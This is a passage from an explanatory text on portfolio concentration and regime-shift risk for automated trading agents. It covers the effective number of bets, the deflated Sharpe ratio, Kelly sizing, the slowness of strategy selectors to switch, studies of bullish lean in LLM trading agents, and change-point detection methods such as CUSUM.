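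Correlation is also a poor measure for strategies with rare, large losses. Two strategies might sell insurance against a crash, one in American shares and one in European shares. For years they collect small premiums and their returns show little correlation, so the formula counts two bets, but in a crash both lose at once. Kirchner and Zunckel (2011), in *Measuring Portfolio Diversification*, propose a measure based on the entropy, or mathematical uncertainty, of the whole range of possible final values of the portfolio. It accounts for extreme losses, and it works for derivatives that cost nothing to enter and so have no weight in the portfolio. It still needs an estimate of how likely those losses are, and a short record may not contain any.

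The formula's most basic limit is that it ignores the size of the bet. An account with 10 per cent of its capital in the ten strategies has the same 1.2 effective bets as an account with 200 per cent in them.

### Shared factors and stress

Factor regression can identify what the strategies have in common, which the effective number of bets does not. A factor is a source of risk that moves many investments at once, such as the whole share market, interest rates or the price of oil. Regressing the account's returns on those of several factors shows how much of the account's variance comes from each.

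Market movements explain about 95 per cent of the example account's variance and nearly all of the correlation between strategies, since a beta of 1.3 would by itself produce a correlation of 0.78. Index futures are contracts whose value rises and falls with a share index, so investors who sell them gain when the market falls. If the operator sold $1.3 million of them, the account's volatility would drop from 20 to about 4 per cent, and the remaining risk would amount to roughly five independent bets.

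Attilio Meucci, a specialist in portfolio risk, turned this kind of breakdown into a single figure, which he also called the effective number of bets. His method divides the portfolio's variance among uncorrelated factors. If the share of factor i is p_i, the effective number is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). Four equal shares give 4, and a single factor with all the variance gives 1. If 95 per cent of the variance comes from the market and 5 per cent from everything else, the result is again about 1.2.

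The effective number of bets depends heavily on how the software chooses the factors. Meucci's original version used principal components, the uncorrelated combinations of holdings that explain the most variance. If an account holds ten equal strategies and every pair has the same positive correlation, all of the account's variance falls on the first component, so the result is 1 even if the correlation is only 0.01. A later version by Meucci and colleagues uses the uncorrelated factors closest to the original holdings. By symmetry, it gives 10 for the same account, even if the correlation is 0.8. A supervisor given either figure should also ask for the variance shares of named factors, because "95 per cent from the share market" is much harder to misread.

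The last step is to repeat the calculation for a stressed market, because correlations tend to rise in a crisis. Medo and colleagues followed 20 Dow shares from 1973 to 2008 and found an effective number of almost seven in 1994 but only about two around the crash of October 1987. Such a change does the most harm to accounts that look diversified. If the correlation between ten strategies rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the effective number falls from 3.6 to 1.6 and the account's volatility rises by half, even if no single strategy becomes more volatile. The example account has little diversification left to lose, so its main danger is a more volatile market. If market volatility doubles to 30 per cent, the account's volatility rises to about 39 per cent.

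### How selection by past results creates concentration

An agent can end up with a concentrated account without choosing one. One cause is that past results depend heavily on luck, so an agent that picks the strategy with the best past results from many candidates is picking the luckiest one.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out how much luck to expect. If a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the ratio measured over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of N such strategies has an expected ratio of approximately

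(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The result is 1.57 for ten strategies and about 2.5 for 100. A selector that backtests 100 worthless strategies on one year of data should therefore expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, which most investors would consider outstanding.

More data reduces the problem slowly, because the expected maximum ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. Over five years, the best of 100 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of 1.1. Bailey and colleagues calculate that testing more than 45 independent strategies on five years of data almost guarantees finding one with a ratio of 1 and no real merit. Testing the winner on data held back from the search doesn't solve the problem if the search can be repeated until something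 passes.

In a bull market, ranking strategies by performance tends to fill the account with high-beta strategies, rather than the random assortment that luck alone would produce. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the market gained 25 per cent, government bills paid 4 per cent and the strategies had no skill, only a volatility of 10 per cent each from their own luck. A strategy with a beta of 1.3 would be expected to earn about 27 percentage points more than bills, and one with a beta of 0.3 about 6 points more. If the selector ranked by return, the low-beta strategy would beat the high-beta one only about 7 per cent of the time. Ranking by Sharpe ratio would raise that to only about 25 per cent, even though the ratio divides excess return by volatility, which is higher for the high-beta strategy.

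### Correcting for luck

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, corrects for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The calculation first sets a luck threshold, SR₀, equal to the expected maximum from the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. It then compares the winner's ratio, SR, with that threshold:

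deflated Sharpe ratio = Z[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)SR²/4)]

Z is the standard normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and s is their skewness, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. Their kurtosis, k, measures how often extreme returns occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 after one year of daily trading, with normally distributed returns. If it was the only strategy tried, the threshold is zero and the result is above 0.99. If it was the best of 100, the threshold is also about 2.5 and the result falls to about 0.5. The best of 100 would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to reach 0.95, or about 1.9 with a five-year record.

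The Sharpe ratios in the formula must be in the same units as the returns. Entering an annual ratio with daily data pushes the result to almost 1, according to the documentation for fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, a software function that does the calculation. A supervisor who sees a result near 1 in an agent's own report should check for this error first. A result of 0.95 does not mean that the strategy has a 95 per cent chance of being good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors in interpreting the ratio. The chance that a winning strategy is good also depends on how many good strategies were in the original pool.

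The correction needs a full count of trials, including discarded ones. An agent that writes its own strategies can test hundreds in a day, so its operator must log each test as it happens. Near-copies count for less than independent ideas, and Bailey and colleagues suggest using principal components to estimate the number of independent trials. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) take a related approach and calculate how much to reduce a reported Sharpe ratio (the "haircut") given the number of tests behind it.

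Neither correction removes the effect of a bull market. The luck threshold depends on how much the Sharpe ratios differ across the pool and assumes they are centered on zero. If every strategy has a high ratio because the market rose, the ratios may differ little, the threshold will be low, and the winner will pass easily. The selector should therefore subtract beta times the market's return above Treasury bills from each strategy's results before calculating the ratio. In the bull-market example, this removes the high-beta strategy's entire average advantage.

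### Why optimisers favour the most overestimated returns

Some agents pass their forecasts to an optimiser, a program that looks for the split of money across investments with the best expected return for a given risk. The optimiser treats each forecast as exact. Among investments with similar true prospects, the highest forecast is usually the one most inflated by error, and the optimiser puts the most money into that investment.

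Correlation makes the problem much worse. Suppose two strategies both have a volatility of 20 per cent and a true average return of 8 per cent above Treasury bills, but the agent estimates 10 per cent for the first and 6 per cent for the second. If they are uncorrelated, the optimiser puts 62.5 per cent of the money in the first and 37.5 per cent in the second. If their correlation is 0.8, it puts 162.5 per cent in the first and shorts the second by 62.5 per cent, using the short position as a hedge and treating the 4-point gap as nearly riskless profit. If the account can't go short, all the money goes into the first. But with ten years of data, the estimated gap between two strategies this correlated has a standard deviation of about 4 points from chance alone, so the optimiser has concentrated the account in response to sampling error.

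*Missing Information and Asset Allocation* also notes that optimised portfolios are very often concentrated in a few assets. Upper and lower limits on each weight prevent this, but many weights then sit at their limits, so whoever sets the limits largely determines the portfolio. The paper instead proposes setting a minimum for the effective number of positions, which is 1 divided by the Herfindahl index of the portfolio weights. This spreads money over more positions, but those positions can still all be exposed to the same risk.

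A minimum-variance portfolio uses only volatilities and correlations to find the weights with the lowest risk. Because it doesn't use return forecasts, it avoids their errors, which makes it a useful standard for judging how concentrated an agent's choices are.

### The TradeArena experiment with 51 shares

Xue (2026) made that comparison in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* using TradeArena, a test environment that only simulates trades. At each step, TradeArena records the market data, the weights the agent proposes, any changes by the risk gate (code outside the agent that cuts or blocks orders that break a limit), the simulated trades and the resulting portfolio. Because TradeArena records the proposed weights separately from the final holdings, reviewers can see concentration that the risk gate later removes.

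The experiment used hourly prices for 51 large American shares. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions, about a week of trading, and gave every share a weight each time. The risk gate capped each share at 8 per cent of the account and limited how much the agent could trade. A rule-based agent, a minimum-variance portfolio and a buy-and-hold portfolio were tested in the same market.

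| Portfolio | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal positions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.019 | about 51 |
| Minimum variance | 0.023 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.035 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 22 |
| Rule-based agent | 0.062 | 16 |

Both language models were more concentrated than the minimum-variance portfolio, but the rule-based agent was more concentrated than either. These figures seem to describe what the accounts held after the risk gate and the simulated market had processed the agents' orders. When Xue slowed execution for the rule-based agent, its index rose from 0.062 to 0.081, although the gate made the same number of changes. The simulator filled only 44 per cent of the agent's orders in that test, according to TradeArena's published results. The buy-and-hold figure is slightly below 1/51, the minimum for a fully invested account, which suggests that the index counts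 cash in the way that makes an account look more diversified.

The proposed weights show the concentration much more clearly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two classes of listed shares, whose hourly returns had a correlation of 0.994. Two equal positions with that correlation amount to 1.003 bets. In at least two of its decisions, GPT-5.5 proposed weights for the two classes that added up to 160 per cent of the account's capital, and the gate cut the total to less than 10 per cent. Gemini proposed 100 per cent for the same pair, which the gate cut to 5.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 also proposed 160 per cent for the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Chevron, which had a correlation of 0.905. The models mostly justified these weights by citing each share's own recent rise, and they rarely mentioned diversification.

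Xue concludes that the models can make a good case for individual shares but don't turn correlations into limits on the whole portfolio. The proposals fit that reading, but a simpler explanation may be that the models used the weight field to rate each share separately, not to divide up one budget. Every published example from GPT-5.5 adds up to exactly 160 per cent, and every one from Gemini to exactly 100. The danger to an operator is similar under either explanation, because without a gate the software would have tried to trade on those numbers.

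The number of changes the gate made is weaker evidence. Xue cites the counts, 2,924 for GPT-5.5 and 1,200 for Gemini, as a sign of poor portfolio reasoning, but the gate also made 2,040 changes to the buy-and-hold portfolio, which was the least concentrated of all. Xue also calculates from an average absolute correlation of 0.219 that the 51 shares amount to 4.56 independent ones. That figure is 1/r, the upper limit however many shares are held, and the formula for 51 equal positions gives 4.3. Both figures describe the whole list of shares, and the paper does not report an effective number of bets for each model's portfolio.

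The study is a single-author preprint based on one week of data and two models. Xue reached the models through an intermediary service, Poe, which may have altered their behaviour. The TradeArena project was still asking for independent reproductions when it released version 0.2. The experiment is good evidence that two strong models can propose the same bet twice under different names, but it can't show how often they do so or whether they would in a bear market.

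### When the forecast is good

A very good forecast can justify a very concentrated account. An investor who can tell which of ten strategies will do best earns less by spreading money over all ten. The Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly, gives the share of capital to stake on a favourable bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. For a bet that doubles or loses the stake, Medo and colleagues give the optimal share as 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning. The optimal stake is therefore 10 per cent of capital when the chance of winning is 55 per cent, 20 per cent when it is 60, and 80 per cent when it is 90.

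The agent runs into trouble if it overestimates its edge. Suppose it starts with $1 million and makes 100 bets, each with a true 55 per cent probability of winning, and that it wins 55 and loses 45.

| Probability the agent assumes | Share staked on each bet | Final capital |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | $1.46 million |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | $1.65 million |
| 60% | 20% | $0.99 million |
| 65% | 30% | $0.20 million |

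An agent that is right more often than not, but sets its stakes by the Kelly rule using an overestimated accuracy of 60 per cent, makes nothing. If it assumes 65 per cent, it loses four-fifths of its capital even though its forecasts have a real edge. Underestimating the edge does far less harm, because staking half the ideal amount keeps about three-quarters of the growth rate. Many investors who use the rule therefore stake only a fraction of what it recommends.

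A trading agent can rarely estimate its edge precisely enough to justify the full Kelly exposure. For an investment with a steady average return, that exposure is approximately the return above bills divided by the variance. The example account earns 8 points more than bills with a volatility of 20 per cent, so its Kelly exposure is 0.08 divided by 0.04, or 200 per cent. If the true excess return is 4 points, that exposure gives no more long-run growth than holding bills. Telling 8 points from 4 would take decades, because the standard error of the average return is still 4 points after 25 years. An estimate based on the best of 100 backtests is even less reliable, because it is likely to be too high.

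Underestimating the correlation between bets can also make an agent stake far too much. For ten simultaneous bets, each with a 55 per cent chance of winning, the approximation that Medo and colleagues use gives a total stake of about 92 per cent of capital if the bets are independent, but only 12 per cent if their correlation is 0.8. An agent that mistakes the second situation for the first stakes more than seven times what it should. In a simulation by Medo and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.2, an investor who assumed zero could lose wealth over time even though every bet was favourable, while overestimating the correlation by a similar amount did little harm.

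The Kelly rule therefore supports concentration only if the agent still has an edge after correction for luck and beta, and the operator has counted correlated positions as one bet. An operator who wants a concentrated account should write down the assumed edge and the largest acceptable loss before the agent starts trading. A reviewer can then check whether the operator intended the concentration or it resulted from selection.

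## Why automatic selection keeps a strategy after the market has changed

A trading agent can stay with a losing strategy for months without any fault in its software. A strategy selector does so because old gains still outweigh recent losses, and a reinforcement-learning policy does so because holding positions was profitable in its training data. Language models are harder to diagnose. They may favour buying from the start, retrieve examples from the last bull market, or generate arguments for a view they have already written down.

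### How old gains delay a selector

Suppose a selector puts all its money into whichever of two strategies has the higher total return so far. One strategy is long shares and the other is defensive. For 500 trading days, about two years, the long strategy beats the defensive one by 0.05 per cent a day and builds a lead of 25 percentage points (ignoring compounding). Then the market turns, and the long strategy loses to the defensive one by 0.10 per cent a day. The selector switches only after 250 days of falling prices, by which time the delay has cost a $1 million account about $250,000.

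The delay is the length of the rise multiplied by the daily lead and divided by the daily loss, so a longer bull market makes the selector slower to switch. After a ten-year rise with the same daily lead and loss, the ranking would take five years to reverse.

A selector that uses only the past 60 days of data reverses much sooner. After 20 days of falling prices, its window contains 40 days at +0.05 and 20 days at -0.10, which cancel out. At these rates, the delay is always a third of the window. In this example, the delay costs about $20,000.

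Another remedy keeps the whole record but stops any strategy's weight from falling too close to zero. Under ordinary exponential weighting, each day the selector multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(η × return), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With a learning rate of 100, the long strategy's weight grows by about 5 per cent a day relative to the defensive one's. After 500 days the ratio is 72 billion to one, and the two weights then take the same 250 days to become equal again.

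Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share rule, from *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), adds one step. In its common textbook form, the selector takes a small share α of every weight each day and divides the total equally among all N strategies:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight after the day's return + α/N

With a share of 0.1 per cent, the ratio in the example levels off at about 98 to one. When the market turns, the long strategy still has 90 per cent of the money after 20 days, half after 42 and 10 per cent after 64. The delay costs about $42,000. (In Herbster and Warmuth's original version, each strategy's share goes only to the others, and the weights are even after about 35 days.)

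### What a faster switch costs

Real returns are much noisier than this. Suppose the daily gap between the two strategies' returns has a standard deviation of 1.26 percentage points, the same as the example account's daily volatility. Over 60 days of the bull market, the long strategy leads by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.26 times the square root of 60, or 9.8 points. The 60-day lead is therefore negative about 38 per cent of the time, and the selector holds the defensive strategy on those days even though the market has not changed.

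| Days of results used | Delay after the turn, without noise | Bull-market days on which the wrong strategy ranks first, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 days | 43% |
| 60 | 20 days | 38% |
| 250 | 83 days | 27% |
| 500 | 167 days | 19% |

Fixed-share weighting has the same problem. At a learning rate of 100, an ordinary good or bad day changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of about 3.5, so noise alone would swing the money back and forth. A learning rate of 10 cuts that factor to 1.13, but the reversal then takes about 160 days even without noise.

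No setting removes the trade-off between delay and false alarms, because returns contain too little information. Distinguishing a lead of 0.05 per cent a day from a deficit of 0.10 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, takes about 760 days of data. Hourly prices wouldn't help, because the precision of an average return depends on the length of the period, not on how often the agent samples it. Statistical detectors that also use volatility have more information, but they face the same trade-off.

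Trading costs further reduce the 60-day selector's advantage. Over the full 750 days, the selector that uses the whole record would on average finish about 23 points behind an investor who always held the better strategy, and the 60-day selector would finish about 17 points behind. But the 60-day selector would switch about 40 times, compared with about 15 for the other. If each switch costs 0.2 per cent of the account, the extra switches use up about 5 of the 6 points gained.

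### Policies trained on rising prices

Training can produce the same result in a reinforcement-learning policy, even though it doesn't rank strategies. Suppose the training data contain 20 occasions when shares fell 5 per cent in a week. Prices rose 3 per cent over the next month after 18 of them, and fell a further 10 per cent after the other two. Holding earned 1.7 per cent on average and selling earned nothing, so training pushes the policy towards holding. In a bear market, where perhaps half of such dips lead to a further 10 per cent fall, holding loses 3.5 per cent on average.

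The policy could learn to sell before the dangerous dips if its inputs distinguished them from other dips, for instance through higher volatility, but two examples are too few to learn this reliably. Many training methods also learn only from actions the policy tries, so as it sells less often, it gets fewer examples of what selling earns.

Retraining helps only when the new data have enough weight. If the operator retrains on the latest five years, or 1,260 trading days, only 5 per cent of the data will come from the falling market three months after the market turns. With the returns in the two-strategy example, the long strategy would have the better average in the training data until 420 days after the turn. A policy that can recognise the falling market from its inputs may adapt sooner. But the operator also has to test each new version, and testing on last year's rising prices favours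 versions that hold the asset.

Some evidence comes from *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own system with five reinforcement-learning methods on 13 cryptocurrencies. In the run it broke down by market condition, each reinforcement-learning policy kept almost the same share of its money in cash whether prices were rising, falling or without a clear trend. That share ranged from 7 to 20 per cent across methods. Pei and colleagues attribute this to inputs that contained only prices and so gave no signal of the market's condition.

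Two of the policies, MAPPO and MADDPG, had learned little more than to hold every coin. MAPPO's Sharpe ratios were 2.26 in rising markets, 0.51 in falling ones and 0.03 in trendless ones. An equal split among the 13 coins, with no learning, scored 2.26, 0.50 and 0.04. The policies trained online, which normally means they kept learning during the test, so updating alone was not enough to change their behaviour.

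### Whether language models lean towards buying

Optimistic training text, a common explanation for bullish language models, can't be the whole cause, because most models should then share the lean, and they don't. In *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), five open models read equal numbers of matched positive and negative arguments about each of 427 large American companies and had to choose between buying and selling. A score of +1 means a model always bought, -1 that it always sold, and 0 that it did each equally often.

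| Model | Score | Share of decisions to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 50% |
| Mistral-24B | -0.029 | 49% |

Outside investing, *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 pairs of scenarios in ten languages and found that 14 gave overly optimistic probability estimates. Anthropic's larger models, Opus and Sonnet, were pessimistic. Alignment training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users, reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models tested and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. Later training can therefore change the bias a model learns from its original training text.

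Gaps in the training text may matter as much as its tone. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research in which American-trained models gave more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies, apparently because their training data contained less about those companies. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) attributes models' fixed product preferences to training data and warns of a feedback loop in which recommended companies attract money and attention and so are recommended more often.

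An agent's bias can also come from the material it is given that day. *Fin-Bias* (2026) placed analysts' ratings, some fake, inside long reports and found that models' decisions moved towards the ratings. Larger models were not reliably less influenced by them. If analysts are slow to downgrade shares after the market turns, an agent that reads their reports may also be slow to react.

### How models respond to contrary evidence

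An initial lean would matter less if contrary evidence easily overturned it. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), using the same 427 companies and six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated fictional items of evidence, each containing a prediction that the share price would rise or fall by 5 per cent.

Each model made ten buy-or-sell decisions per company, with equal evidence on both sides. The preference score was the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. Llama-4-Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, DeepSeek-V3 between 0.63 and 0.84, and GPT-4.1 between 0.34 and 0.48. A model choosing at random would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1's preferences were weaker than they look.

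Lee and colleagues then strengthened the evidence against each model's preference. When all the evidence opposed it, the models reversed their decisions almost every time. When only a majority of the items did, such as three out of five, the models reversed much less often, especially those with strong preferences. In another test, each side had the same number of items, but the moves claimed in the opposing items were as large as 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the supporting ones. Even at 15 per cent, most models reversed less than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most balanced preferences between investment styles, reversed most readily.

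These results are consistent with an agent keeping its position while the news is mixed, as it usually is early in a bear market. But the experiment tested a single decision on invented evidence, with no earlier trade to defend. Some resistance may also be reasonable, since a model with good prior knowledge of a company should discount weak claims. Lee and colleagues note that reasoning models might simply add up the stated percentages.

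The direction of the preferences also matters. Lee and colleagues report that most models favour large companies, but their score has no sign, so it shows only that the models held firmer views about those companies. Their test of investment style does show direction. All six models more often chose arguments that a price trend would reverse than arguments that it would continue, though the difference was statistically significant for only four. In a bear market, that preference would lead an agent to buy shares because they had fallen.

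*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the opposite tendency when a model forecast the next month's return from anonymous monthly returns alone. Its forecasts followed recent returns, with a coefficient of 0.394 on the latest month, so an extra 10 percentage points of return that month raised the forecast by about 4 points. The difference may come from the input, since one experiment used written arguments and the other used numbers. A model that extrapolates mainly from the last month should turn bearish soon after prices fall, so extrapolation can explain buying late in a rise better than holding through a long fall.

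### Memory and attachment to a thesis

An agent's memory can bias it towards the old regime even if its model has no such bias. Suppose the agent retrieves the five past episodes most similar to today's fall in prices. If its memory comes from a bull market in which nine out of ten such falls soon reversed, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five examples show a recovery. All the retrieved examples would then support buying, even though they come from market conditions that no longer hold. Hua and colleagues warn that memory can also tie an agent's search for predictive variables too closely to past regimes. They add that noisy returns can make it hard to tell which decision caused a gain, so an agent may store a lucky trade as a lesson.

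A separate problem is that an agent may favour a thesis because it has already stated it. If it wrote last month that a company would benefit from falling interest rates, it may read new information as support for that claim. Lee and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simply making a choice raised a model's confidence in it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to find a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fitted. The models often proposed sequences that agreed with their current guess instead of ones that could disprove it. Instructions designed to counter this habit raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. The task did not involve markets, but the result suggests asking a trading agent what evidence would disprove its thesis, then having it look for that evidence.

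A lean towards buying can also affect which evidence the agent finds. Park and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write search queries about a company's latest earnings call, choose which passages to read, and then decide whether to buy. They compared the normal model with a version whose lean they had removed by adjusting a single unit inside the network. The adjusted version's queries put 88 per cent more emphasis on possible bad news, and the passages it opened put 41 per cent more. An agent with a bullish lean may therefore produce a well-sourced case for holding because it searched too little for evidence against it.

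An instruction to be cautious may lose its effect as the agent's input gets longer. Park and colleagues gave the same model a bearish instruction and added unrelated company transcripts. The instruction's effect faded as the input grew from about 550 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The adjustment inside the network kept its effect, but operators of closed commercial models can't make it because they don't have access to the model's internals. Both experiments used one small model, so larger models may follow instructions more reliably.

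A reviewer can separate the causes by running three versions of the agent on the same day's data: one with no memory or earlier thesis, one with only the memory, and one with only the thesis. Each version needs many runs because models give varying answers to the same prompt. If the agent chooses to buy even without the memory or thesis, the cause is the model, its standing instructions or the day's input. If its decision changes only when it is given its earlier thesis, the operator can have it reassess each position from scratch at fixed intervals.

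### Market Regime Council

Pei and colleagues designed Market Regime Council to adjust the influence of several agents as the market changes. Three language-model agents study prices, blockchain activity, and economic and social-media data respectively. Each proposes a portfolio, each pair debates a joint one, and a fourth model combines all the views into another. The system then gives each of the three agents credit for its average contribution to the groups it could join, known as its Shapley value. For the first agent, this is

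φ₁ = v₁/3 + (v₁₂ − v₂)/6 + (v₁₃ − v₃)/6 + (v₁₂₃ − v₂₃)/3

where v measures the past performance of a group's portfolio. Older results count for less, and their weight falls by about two-thirds every 252 days. In the two-strategy example, a memory of that length would take about 90 days to reverse the ranking.

To respond faster, the system multiplies each agent's weight by a number that depends on the market's return over the past 30 days, relative to its volatility. The price agent's multiplier is 1.5 in a strong bull regime and 0.6 in a strong bear regime, and the economic agent's multipliers are the reverse. Other rules adjust the amount of cash and shift money between coins.

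The test covered March 2023 to December 2025, with five runs of the system:

| Portfolio | Total return, no costs | Sharpe ratio, no costs | Sharpe ratio, 0.10% trading cost | Maximum drawdown, no costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Regime Council | 440% | 1.51 | 1.23 | 34.1% |
| Equal split of 13 coins | 280% | 1.14 | 1.13 | 42.8% |
| Bitcoin, bought and held | 271% | 1.23 | 1.23 | 32.0% |

The headline return excludes trading costs, although the system's annual turnover is about 129 times the account's value. At a cost of 0.10 per cent per trade, its Sharpe ratio was no better than that of holding Bitcoin.

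Reweighting by regime contributed little. When Pei and colleagues replayed the runs without the regime multiplier, the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.022, compared with 0.157 when they removed the rule that sets the amount of cash. That rule also uses the regime score, so detecting the regime may have helped mainly by changing how much the account held in coins.

The replay also tested ordinary exponential weighting as a way to combine the agents. Its overall Sharpe ratio before costs was 1.455, compared with 1.374 for equal weights. But over the worst 252-day period, its Sharpe ratio was 0.412, compared with 0.574 for equal weights. The delay calculation would suggest this pattern for a method that learns only from past results. Market Regime Council had a Sharpe ratio of 0.608 in its own worst period.

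The test period didn't include a sustained bear market, so it provides little evidence of how the system would behave in one. The system labelled 285 days as bear days, but an equal split of the coins still gained 10.4 per cent over those days. After the first 100 days, the economic agent's average weight fell from 0.42 to 0.15. Pei and colleagues expect the weight to recover in a sustained bear market.

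Information from the test period may also have influenced the design. The system holds at least 18 per cent in Bitcoin when the market has no clear trend. Pei and colleagues justify this minimum by noting that Bitcoin gained 40.9 per cent in such periods while a basket of other coins lost 8.5 per cent. Those figures closely match the results for the test period, although they say they fixed all the settings beforehand. The sentiment labels for social-media posts came from a collection made after the test period. The language models behind the agents were released in late 2025, so their training data may include information about much of that period.

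### When keeping the strategy is right

Many apparent market turns reverse, and an agent that abandons its strategy near the bottom misses the recovery. Suppose a share index falls from 100 to 80 and then returns to 100. An agent that starts with $1 million, sells at 85 and buys back at 95, once the recovery looks secure, ends with about $895,000, while an investor who did nothing still has $1 million. The passive portfolio in StockBench likewise recovered after the market fell in April 2025.

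A strategy's long record is also evidence, and a few bad weeks are usually consistent with it. In the two-strategy example, a selector that ignored every 60-day loss during the bull market would have been right every time.

The argument for persistence depends on the account surviving until prices recover. An unleveraged investor in a broad index can wait, but a broker or exchange may close a leveraged position before any recovery. Concentration also weakens the argument, because a single company or cryptocurrency may never regain its old price. After a 26 per cent loss in a bear market, the example account needs a 35 per cent gain to recover. Halving its exposure at the first serious sign of a downturn would limit further losses and keep half of any rebound, and the agent would not have to decide at once whether the bull market is over.

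## Recognising a regime shift in time

Halving exposure at the first sign of trouble gives the operator more time, but they still have to tell a regime shift from a bad month. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, at first for factory inspection. Every detector they devised raises more false alarms when it is set to react faster, and there is a theoretical limit to how fast any detector can be. Within that limit, a detector can pick up a change in volatility quickly but a change in average return only very slowly.

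### The cumulative-sum test

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It takes in one observation a day and two descriptions of how such observations behave, one for the present regime and one for the regime the operator fears. It produces a running score, and an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the rule in this form:

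score today = max(0, score yesterday + ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)])

Here x is today's observation, p₀(x) is its probability density under the present regime, and p₁(x) is its density under the feared one.

Suppose a share index normally has a daily volatility of 1 per cent, and the operator wants to know when it has doubled to 2. Each day adds 0.375x² − 0.69 to the score, where x is the day's return in per cent. A move of 0.5 per cent lowers the score by 0.6, and a move of 3 per cent raises it by 2.7. The score can't fall below zero, so years of calm can't push it so low that the alarm is delayed. A selector that ranks strategies by their total past return has no such floor, so a long bull market slows its response to a change.

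Five years contain about 1,260 trading days, and setting the threshold at the natural logarithm of that number, 7.1, keeps the average time between false alarms at five years or more. With that threshold, daily moves of 3, 2, 1, 3 and 3 per cent would set off the alarm on the fifth day.

An operator rarely knows what the new regime will look like. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes a version of the test that calculates the score each day for whichever new regime best fits the recent data. Lorden and Moshe Pollak later developed versions that need less computation because they estimate the new regime only from data up to the day before.

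### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model estimates the probability that the market is in each of several regimes. It calculates these probabilities from returns, the average return and volatility of each regime, and the daily probability of switching between regimes. The economist James Hamilton introduced the approach for macroeconomic data, and others applied it to financial markets, according to *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion* (2026).

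Each day, the model first adjusts yesterday's regime probabilities for the chance of an overnight switch. It then multiplies each probability by the density of today's return in that regime and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In an example model with two regimes, daily volatility is 1 per cent when the market is calm and 2 per cent when it is turbulent. Each day, a calm market has a 1 per cent chance of becoming turbulent, and a turbulent market has a 5 per cent chance of becoming calm. If the probability of turbulence was 2 per cent yesterday and the index drops 3 per cent today, that probability rises to 30 per cent. A second 3 per cent drop the next day raises it to 86 per cent.

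False alarms depend on two settings, the probability of turbulence at which the operator acts and the probability of a switch that the model assumes. If the model assumed a 0.1 per cent daily probability that the calm regime would end, and started from a 0.2 per cent probability of turbulence, the same two days would raise the probability of turbulence to only 38 per cent.

A learned regime model may add little to a plain measure of volatility. The Bitcoin paper rejected such a model because it could overfit a short training period, and instead split days at the median volatility. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gave the output of a three-regime hidden Markov model to software that predicts the errors of a share-ranking model. The software already used recent market volatility as an input. At a horizon of 20 days, adding the regime output changed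 the correlation between predicted and actual errors by less than 0.001.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate the number of days since the last change, which they call the run length. Their method takes the daily observations, a prior assumption about what a new regime might look like, and the probability of a change on any given day. In the simplest version, that probability is constant at 1/λ, where λ is the average length of a regime in days. The method outputs a probability for every possible run length.

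Each day, a run either grows by one day or ends, which resets its length to zero. The method weights each possible run length by how well the data from that run predicted today's observation. If most of the probability moves to short run lengths, a change has probably just occurred.

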